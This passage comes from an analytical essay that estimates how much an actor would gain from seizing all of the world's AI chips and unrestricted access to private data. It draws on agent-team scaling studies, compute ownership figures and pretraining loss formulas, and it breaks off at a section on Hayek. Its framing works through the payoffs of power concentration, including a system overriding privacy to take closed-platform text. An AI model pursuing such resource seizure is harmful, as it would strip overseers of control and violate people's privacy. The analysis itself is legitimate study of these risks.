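Teams of three different small models had a lower correlation and avoided the ceiling. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. In their tests, which also used models of 7 or 8 billion weights, two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones.

They explain this by counting a team's independent sources of evidence instead of its agents. If each new source removes a share α of the remaining uncertainty, K sources leave at most (1 − α)^K of it. If α is 0.3, sixteen agents that all reason in the same way count as one source and leave 70% of the uncertainty, but two that reason differently leave 49%. No team can remove more uncertainty than there was at the start, so the gains from adding agents shrink whether or not the agents reason alike.

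A developer can give agents different instructions to create some variety without using more models. Yang and colleagues assigned different personas to 16 agents that voted on school maths problems, and this raised their score from 89.7% to 92.1%. On science questions, the score rose from 84.9% to 88.9%.

Kim and colleagues had less success with mixed teams when they tried 13 combinations of strong and weak models on the website task. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the strong model. Decentralised ones scored 2 points higher, but most of that gain seems to have come from the stronger member. The three small models in the other two studies had similar abilities, so adding a different one brought new evidence without lowering the average quality much. If one model is much better than the rest, adding weaker ones can make the team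 worse.

Copies of a single model are the easiest systems to link closely, but they add the least new evidence when they work on the same question. This weakens the case for one enormous linked system. If a rival's best model is about as good as a company's own and makes different mistakes, it would be the most useful partner, and the rival would benefit just as much.

### The largest teams of 2026

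Some teams in 2026 were hundreds of times larger than those in the controlled studies. The smaller of these 2026 teams mostly wrote software. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and the compiler can compile the Linux operating system. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how hundreds of agents worked on a single project at once at Cursor, which makes programming tools. They wrote more than a million lines of code and used trillions of tokens.

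In mathematics, much of the work was translating known proofs into Lean. Dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to produce the first complete translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In a second attempt, a team of 1,000 agents did it in 28.7 hours, as Martin (2026) describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. The company Axiom Math used dozens of agents to translate the roughly 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* that the agents also found an error that had gone unnoticed for almost 40 years.

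The largest of these teams produced new mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that they can, because a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time even if the force acting on it is smooth. Nearly 100 agents had previously solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

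| Project | Agents | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | nearly 2,000 sessions | $20,000 | 100,000 lines of code |
| Cursor's project | hundreds | weeks | trillions of tokens | over 1 million lines of code |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first translation | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion tokens written | 13 million lines of Lean |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second translation | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 2 billion tokens written | about 1.9 million lines of Lean |
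| Finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | not public | 43.1 million lines of Lean |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | not public | new proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion tokens written | new proof |

OpenAI's executives said the Navier–Stokes proof cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

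#### Why these teams could be so large

The results rule out a general limit of eight or ten agents. But the small studies found their limits under fixed budgets, which OpenAI did not have. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. Even if a single agent could have found the proof with far fewer tokens, it might have taken years.

The formula for effective team size doesn't apply here either, because the agents weren't all estimating the same thing. Agents that prove different parts of a theorem each contribute something new, even if they are identical copies. In a long proof, agents can prove thousands of small statements separately, and all of them can then use the results. Lean also checks each statement, so agents can build on each other's work without judging whether it is right. These checks prevent most of the errors that spread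 through Kim and colleagues' independent teams.

These large teams also exchanged few messages for their size. The agents sent 2.7 million messages during the 88 hours they spent solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about 270 per agent and less than one for every 18 pairs of agents.

In the second Fermat project, a lead agent divided the problem among 999 helpers, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Early attempts in the first project had failed because the agents lost track of what had been done and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this with a shared map showing which statements depended on others and which were ready to prove.

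When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. It could run the team of 1,000 only after each agent had its own virtual machine.

#### What the size of the team contributed

Nobody has published a controlled test of these large teams against smaller ones. The two Fermat projects come closest, since the second team was at least ten times as large and finished in about a ninth of the time. But the second team used a newer model, and it started with 47 proved statements from the first project and a list of 60 to prove. These advantages probably explain much of the saving in tokens and some of the saving in time.

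The larger team seems to have used its agents less intensively. It had at least ten times as many agents as the first team but wrote only about three times as much text, at about 70 million tokens an hour compared with 23 million. Many of its 1,000 agents were presumably waiting for Lean to check a proof or for another agent to finish a statement they needed. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern when some of the work has to happen in sequence, though the extra agents may still have been useful.

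In the Navier–Stokes project, people also did some of the coordination. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, and moved more agents to it from other problems when the solution for the Euler equations made it look promising. They used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the researcher Dan Roberts compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". The group that found the proof had received such help, so the result doesn't show that 10,000 agents can direct themselves.

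The quality of the model may have mattered more than the size of the team. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026 the company announced 372 further results on open problems in mathematics and computer science. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost every one from a single prompt. Large teams may still be necessary for the hardest problems, but a group with many agents and a weaker model can't count on matching a competitor with a better model.

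The large teams also worked on tasks with unusually clear tests of success, since Lean either accepts or rejects a proof and a compiler either builds Linux or fails. Many decisions that would matter in a contest for power, such as whether to trust a rival to honour an agreement, have no such test. Ten thousand copies of one model could investigate more aspects of the question than one could, assuming they all pursue the same goal. But if they share a wrong assumption about the rival, polling more of them won't reveal it.

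## How much computing power exists and what more of it would buy

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI bases this unit on each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, which are about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million.

Some of these chips were not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating if chips start running three months after sale, and about 12 million if they take six months.

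Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owned about a quarter. But these companies rent out many of their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much capacity each leading developer used in December 2025. The last column of the table multiplies the 16 million operating H100-equivalents by each developer's share.

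| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | All operating chips, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 9.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 13.4 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.1 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 26.0 |

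Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the total in operation. Other chips ran image generators, social media recommendation systems, or smaller companies' models.

Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. About 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, the total would reach roughly 53 million by the end of the year.

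### Nine times OpenAI's computing power

Suppose OpenAI had gained control of every operating AI chip in the world at the end of 2025. It would have had 9.2 times as much computing power as before. This sounds like an enormous lead, but OpenAI's own capacity had grown about fourfold in each of the previous two years. At that rate, it would have grown 9.2-fold in

ln 9.2 / ln 4 ≈ 1.6 years

Uncertainty about the number of chips changes this result less than one might expect. With 12 million operating chips and the top of the range for OpenAI, the total is 5.5 times OpenAI's capacity, or 1.2 years of growth. With all 20 million chips and the bottom of the range, it is 16 times, or two years. The five developers in the table alone would together have had 3.5 times OpenAI's capacity, or about 11 months of growth.

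The multiple also shrinks if OpenAI grows faster than the rest of the world. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to roughly triple that year and OpenAI's to roughly quadruple, which would reduce the multiple from 9.2 to 6.9. Anthropic is growing quickly too. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

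### How loss depends on size and text

The benefit of nine times the computing power would depend on how its owner used it. The best-studied use is *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Researchers measure the result by the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 25%, its loss on that word is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. The model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

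In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the *irreducible loss*, which remains however large the model is, because most sentences can continue in several ways. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. Their sum is the *reducible loss*.

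The numbers the DeepMind team published for this formula were wrong. They implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight, although the team's other methods pointed to about 20, the ratio it used for its own large model, Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and repeated the fit. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding had made the published numbers even less accurate. Their version is

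L = 1.8172 + 482/N^0.3478 + 2,085/D^0.3658

and it agrees with the ratio of about 20.

#### Dividing a budget between weights and text

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. At the best split, making the model 1% larger would reduce the loss by as much as adding 1% more text. From this condition, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives the following rules for a budget of C operations:

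N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β))

D grows in proportion to C^(α/(α+β))

With the corrected numbers, the exponents are 0.51 and 0.49. With four times the compute, the best model therefore has about twice as many weights and trains on about twice as much text. The best number of tokens per weight stays nearly constant because α and β are almost equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains. Researchers still disagree about the number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the usual figure of 20, while *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates about 36 from DeepMind's data.

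Putting the best N and D back into the formula shows what a larger budget achieves:

reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.178)

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 49 times as much computing, and halving it again takes another 49 times as much.

### One training run nine times as large

According to the formula, using 9.2 times as much computing power for a training run multiplies the reducible loss by 9.2^(−0.178) = 0.67, a reduction of about a third. The table shows the calculation for a model of Chinchilla's size.

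| | Chinchilla's size | 9.2 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 212 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.0815 | 0.0554 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0501 |
| Total loss | 1.9739 | 1.9227 |

The total falls by only 2.6%. The smaller model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 7.2 equally likely tokens, compared with about 6.8 for the larger model.

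This calculation assumes that chips around the world could work on one training run without losing efficiency, which they can't do now. It also assumes that there is three times as much good text to train on, that training methods stay the same, and that the enlarged company uses the same share of its computing power for its biggest run as OpenAI did.

The last assumption matters most. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and much of the rest presumably went to experiments. If its largest run took a tenth of its capacity, a single run using every chip in the world would be 92 times as large as that one. The reducible loss would fall by about 55%, but the owner would have to shut down every AI product and stop all other research while the run lasted.

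A different fit changes the result very little. The faulty numbers from 2022 give a fall of 29%, and the exponent of 1/6 in *Neural Scaling Universality* gives 31%. A bigger worry is that the largest models in the original data had only about 16 billion weights. *Skaling* (2026) tested how well such formulas predict the losses of models much larger than those used to fit them. When fitted to a restricted set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula had about six times the error of a newer one, but with a full set the two did about equally well. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that seemingly minor choices in the fitting can change the conclusions.

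### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over every token, including many that are easy to predict and many that nobody could predict. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token solution to a maths problem. A fall of 0.051 per token adds up to 51. If all of the improvement were in 20 difficult tokens, the loss on each would fall by about 2.6, making the right token about 13 times as likely. Its probability might rise from 5% to 65%, for example.

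Mistakes also add up over long tasks. Suppose a model makes a fatal error in 1% of the steps, and that this rate falls in proportion to the reducible loss, to 0.67%. The chance of completing a task then changes as follows:

| Steps in the task | 1% errors per step | 0.67% errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 37% | 51% |
| 300 | 5% | 13% |

The improved model does barely better on the short task, but it completes the longest one more than twice as often. In this example, the task length it can finish half the time rises from 69 steps to about 103. That would be very useful, but it wouldn't put the model far ahead of its competitors. Real error rates may fall faster or more slowly than the reducible loss.

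According to a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team found that small improvements in loss can cause disproportionately large changes in behaviour. However, nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given loss.

### What loss leaves out

Pretraining is only the first stage of making a modern model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later.

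OpenAI's models show how large this second contribution can be. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and it attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models.

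The loss formula for pretraining doesn't put an upper limit on what extra chips could achieve, because a company could also spend them on reinforcement learning or on running its models for longer. Neither has a scaling law as well established as the one for pretraining.

### Longer thinking and more copies

A model can use more computing while it works by reasoning for longer, using tools more often, or trying several approaches. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Models may improve more slowly on this test because it gives them little opportunity to use extra computing, or because developers haven't trained them for it. Epoch AI couldn't tell how much of the speedup came from longer reasoning and how much from reinforcement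 learning, because developers increased both at once.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has proposed a way to measure how far spending on inference remains worthwhile. It plots how much an agent improves a piece of work as its budget grows, and compares this with what people would achieve for the same money. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which the two are equal. If an agent makes quick progress with its first $1,000 and then almost stops, another $9,000 will achieve little. The value of a larger inference budget therefore depends on how long the model can keep making progress, which may depend more on its training than on the number of chips available.

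The other option is to run more copies. If OpenAI served customers with all the world's chips instead of half its own, it could serve about 18 times as much demand. More copies would also help with separate research problems. But nine times as many copies working on the same question would provide only about 1.7 times as much independent evidence, at the rate measured in the debates among small models.

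The team that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used a small share of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $500 million in the 88 hours the project took. The project used about $6.5 million of computing at public prices, roughly 1.3% of that spending. The true share was probably lower, since public prices include a profit. OpenAI could have run more than 70 such teams at once if it had stopped everything else. With 9.2 times the chips, it could have run about 700, provided it had enough problems that were worth the expense and whose solutions it could check.

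The number of H100-equivalents can also be a misleading measure of how many agents a pool of chips can run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips run models more efficiently than their arithmetic speed alone suggests. A pool of older chips would therefore run fewer agents than a company's recently bought chips with the same number of H100-equivalents.

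Most of these chips already have paying users. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anyone trying to get a larger share of the chips would have to outbid those users or cut them off.

### More experiments

Developers need computing power to find better methods as well as to apply them. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs. With nine times the chips, a company could test nine times as many ideas, or test each idea in a much larger model.

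Extra computing power would speed up progress more if researchers are short of chips than if they are short of good ideas. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) draws some evidence on this from METR's study of Anthropic. Progress there had become about twice as fast, mainly because of AI assistance, METR thought, while the company's training computing had not started growing any faster. If a lack of chips had been almost entirely responsible for holding back experiments, AI assistance should have made little difference.

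This counts against the view that only chips matter in research. But Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, finds it plausible that a shortage of chips would eventually limit the speed-up to a few times today's pace. In that case, a company whose research was already largely automated would gain more from extra chips than Anthropic would have in 2026.

There is also a competing explanation for why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, observes that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when they began improving about twice as fast. Agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. Both companies may have gained from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic may have done so later. If so, the speed-up is weak evidence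 of how much AI assistance can make up for a shortage of chips.

Some methods also work better at larger scales, which favors companies with more chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures a method's benefit as a *compute multiplier*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase its computing to get the same improvement without the method. For example, the multiplier from adopting the Chinchilla rule for dividing computing between model size and training data grows with the computing budget. The rule it replaced put most of any extra computing into model size, so as budgets grew, models became increasingly too large for the amount of data they were trained on. A small company may not be able to discover such methods, because they barely help in the experiments it can afford.

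### Better methods or more chips

The loss formula lets us compare the gain from a better method with the gain from more chips. If a developer used the same computing power as Chinchilla but trained a model four times as large on a quarter of the text, the reducible loss would be 0.175 instead of 0.157. To reach 0.157 without changing its ratio of text to weights, the developer would need almost 1.9 times as many chips. Switching to Chinchilla's balance would achieve the same loss without extra chips.

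Together, improvements of this kind make training about three times as efficient each year, by the estimate given earlier. At that rate, two years of better methods would help as much as having nine times as many chips.

In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how quickly its pretraining had improved. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI progress comes mainly from training better predictors and proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

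In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fall in the nine months after February would have taken more than five years at the earlier pace.

Steady growth in computing alone shouldn't produce a sudden acceleration. If a developer uses four times as much computing each year with the same methods, the reducible loss falls by 22% a year. Starting from 0.157, it would fall by 0.034 in the first year, 0.027 in the second and 0.021 in the third. A sudden acceleration requires either a jump in computing or better methods.

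gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. By then it also had far more chips available than its earlier training runs had used. This account fits the almost flat results between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The average fall over the whole four years was about 0.047 a year, which is a better guide to the underlying pace than either of METR's two lines if the recent burst was mostly catching up.

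OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing each model took, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from chips and how much from methods. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would help settle the question. Don't Worry About the Vase also reports doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may affect the earlier results, and the test used little text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape could be an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it.

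Two broader indexes of capability stayed on trend, rather than accelerating, when OpenAI's loss departed from its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note in which METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with better pretraining might therefore gain less from thinking for longer, although this is only a hypothesis.

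### How long a compute lead would last

Better methods help a developer catch up with a rival that has more computing power. If OpenAI's computing power from chips grew fourfold each year and its methods became three times as efficient, its effective computing power would grow 12-fold a year. It would then match a run with 9.2 times its current computing power in about 11 months, instead of the 19 or so it would take with chips alone.

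OpenAI's recent results suggest that the time could be even shorter. In the example based on Chinchilla, nine times the computing power reduced the loss by 0.051. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, a reduction of that size would have taken 2.3 years, but at its pace since February it would take about four months. This comparison is rough because the two losses come from different kinds of text and some of OpenAI's improvement came from using more chips.

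These calculations assume that the owner of the larger pool neither improves its methods nor adds chips. If it does both at the same rate as its rivals, it keeps its ninefold lead. A company with more chips can also run more experiments and more AI researchers, so it might well improve its methods faster than its rivals. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027. If those discoveries depend mainly on running huge numbers of AI researchers and experiments, a lead in chips could become a lead in methods. But if a few good ideas account for most of the gains, any competitor that learned of them could quickly close much of the gap.

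The companies' loss records don't show which company is ahead. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in December 2026, but each company tests its models on its own data and in its own units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves can therefore be compared.

Even with a permanent ninefold lead, the difference in loss would shrink as both sides grew. The formula gives a difference of 0.051 for a model of Chinchilla's size and 0.015 for a training run as large as Grok 4's (about 5 × 10²⁶ operations), although the reducible loss still falls by a third. It isn't clear whether the larger model's practical advantage would also shrink, since the remaining errors may be the ones that matter most in difficult work.

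## What unrestricted access to data would add

The value of having all the world's data depends on whether its holder wants to train a model, make a particular decision, or find out about particular people and organisations. A billion old emails might teach a model slightly more about how people write, and would reveal a great deal about the people who wrote them, but they wouldn't help a dispatcher decide where to send a van this afternoon.

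### Ten times as much training text

In the formula for pretraining loss, the term for limited training text is 2,085/D^0.3658, where D is the number of tokens. Ten times as many tokens multiply this term by 10^(−0.3658), or 0.43. Each tenfold increase therefore removes 57% of the loss that more text could still remove. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the figures are:

| Training tokens | Extra loss from limited text | Improvement on the row above |
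|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.075 | |
| 14 trillion | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| 140 trillion | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 1,400 trillion | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The first tenfold increase in text lowers the model's total loss by about 2%, from 1.974 to 1.931. Even unlimited text would lower it only to 1.899, because the model would still have just 70 billion weights.

Training a model on ten times as much text takes ten times as much computing power. A developer with that much computing power would do better to use some of it for a larger model. Extra text helps most when a developer has plenty of chips but is running out of good text to train on.

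### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much text people have written online. They revised their figures in 2024. For the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, they multiplied the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion) by the average amount of text on a page.

| Source | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion |
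| Indexed web | 510 trillion |
| Whole web, including pages closed to search engines | 3,100 trillion |
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | roughly 1,000 trillion |
| Messaging apps such as WhatsApp | roughly 1,000 trillion |

These rows overlap, and the range for the indexed web alone runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can train on only 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. But developers can use good text more than once. With both adjustments, Epoch AI's summary of *Will we run out of data?* puts the effective stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

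Marin's 18 trillion training tokens are about 6% of that stock, but the imagined 10-gigawatt training run would need 2,000 trillion tokens, almost seven times the whole stock. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% each year while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to use up the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

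Unrestricted access would add text from closed platforms and private messages. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens and postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. If access tripled the effective stock from 300 trillion to 900 trillion tokens, the formula gives a fall in loss of only about 0.0035. Villalobos and colleagues expect the real benefit to be smaller than one would expect from the token count, because social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages. They add that the text is split among different companies and that using it would gravely violate people's privacy. Neither obstacle would stop a system with unrestricted access, but the quality of the text would still limit the benefit.

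But the formula may understate how much extra text would help the largest developers. It adds the effects of model size and text separately, which implies that a shortage of text hurts a large model no more than a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion weights on the same small amounts of text, repeating it as often as was useful. The larger the model, the more its performance suffered from having 100 million tokens instead of 400 million. Nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of a frontier model.

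### Using the same text again

A developer that runs short of text can train on it several times. The danger is *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its training text and becomes worse at predicting anything else. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of small models on up to 16 passes through the same text. They added a penalty to the loss formula, which in its simplest form is

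penalty = P × R × N/U

Here R is the number of repeats after the first pass, N is the number of weights, U is the number of different tokens, and P is a constant fitted to the results. Repeated text still counts as training text in the rest of the formula, so the first few repeats usually help more than they harm. But the penalty doubles if the model is twice as large or there are half as many different tokens. In the most detailed version of the formula, each repeat also does more damage than the one before.

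This changes how a developer should use spare computing power. For 500 million different tokens and a fixed computing budget, the ordinary formula gives a model with 700 million weights, trained for ten passes over the data. The new formula gives a model with 2.2 billion weights, trained for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 17.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.

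Better training methods can help models learn more from the same text. For example, *weight decay* makes memorising harder by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. When they used up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, results kept improving as the models got larger.

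Training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions improved the results again. The researchers estimate that, taken to its limit, the combined method would match the usual method trained on 5.17 times as much text. A single small model that learned from eight such models kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so users wouldn't have to run all eight.

If a similar gain were possible at the frontier, it would remove 45% of the loss from limited text, compared with 57% from having ten times as much text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues predict that the gain will persist with more text, but they used only 200 million tokens, and Marin's training text is 90,000 times larger. If they are right, a company with spare chips could make up for much of a rival's lead in data.

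### Writing new text

Models can also produce training text. In 2024, according to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models wrote about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 36 trillion words (about 45 trillion tokens) a year. But models that train repeatedly on other models' output can lose the variety of human writing. Model-written text has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the results and discard the bad ones.

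A safer method is to have a model rewrite human documents, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) tested whether this helps when no outside source of knowledge is available. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text. They taught it to rewrite documents, using only 1,000 examples from a stronger model, and had it rewrite the same text. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites.

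At every model size up to 3 billion weights, the best mixture of original text and rewrites beat the best result from the original text alone. The more computing Roberts and colleagues used, the more rewrites the best mixture contained. For the largest model, rewrites made up 13% of the best mixture when there was enough computing for three passes through the text, and 71% when there was enough for 24. The original text alone did better on general-knowledge questions when the computing budget was small.

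The rewriter had almost no source of facts except the original text, so its rewrites could add very little information about the world. They presumably helped because training on the same facts in several forms made the new model less likely to memorise exact wording. Rewriting can therefore replace additional text of a kind the developer already has, but not records the developer has never seen.

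### Whether private data is different in kind

Another experiment by Roberts and colleagues suggests that the kind of text can matter far more than the amount. They trained models on educational web pages, which contained little good code or mathematics, and on rewrites of those pages by a model trained on specialised collections of both. Each case used about the same amount of computing. The table shows the results in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error similar to loss.

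| Test | Web pages only | Rewrites only |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Code | 1.04 | 0.53 |

On a broad mixture of online text, the best blend of web pages and rewrites lowered the error only from 1.061 to 0.983. Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from the style of the rewrites, since one style was a mathematical explanation. But a model evidently gains a lot from material on a subject that its other training text hardly covers, even when that material has been rewritten.

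OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* points out that developers have built almost all of their models on data from the public web. Most private text by volume is probably messages and posts, which resemble text already used to train models. Hospital records, factories' maintenance logs and the results of failed experiments are different because few people publish anything like them.

A million patient records of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of Marin's training text. Adding them would barely change the loss formula's estimate of a model's average loss, but it might make the model much better at predicting how patients respond to treatment. Private data could therefore give its holder a real advantage in particular fields while adding little to a model's general ability. The size of that advantage is hard to estimate because the companies that train on such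 records rarely publish comparisons.

### Knowledge that is local and changing

Many decisions depend on facts too recent or too particular to be in any training text. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that this is why a central planner can't run an economy efficiently. He conceded that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle.

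Hayek thought that such knowledge could not reach a planner as statistics. To compile statistics, officials have to lump together things that differ in quality or location, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. Circumstances also change daily, so a plan soon goes out of date. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to explain it, as a baker may do when judging by touch whether dough is ready.

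In a market, prices guide some decisions that a planner would otherwise have to make. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, most without ever learning why. Someone with access to all data would know why, which might help them predict how long the shortage will last. That knowledge would be most profitable before the price moved. But once they started buying tin, the price would rise and other people would learn that tin was scarce.

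#### The reply to Hayek

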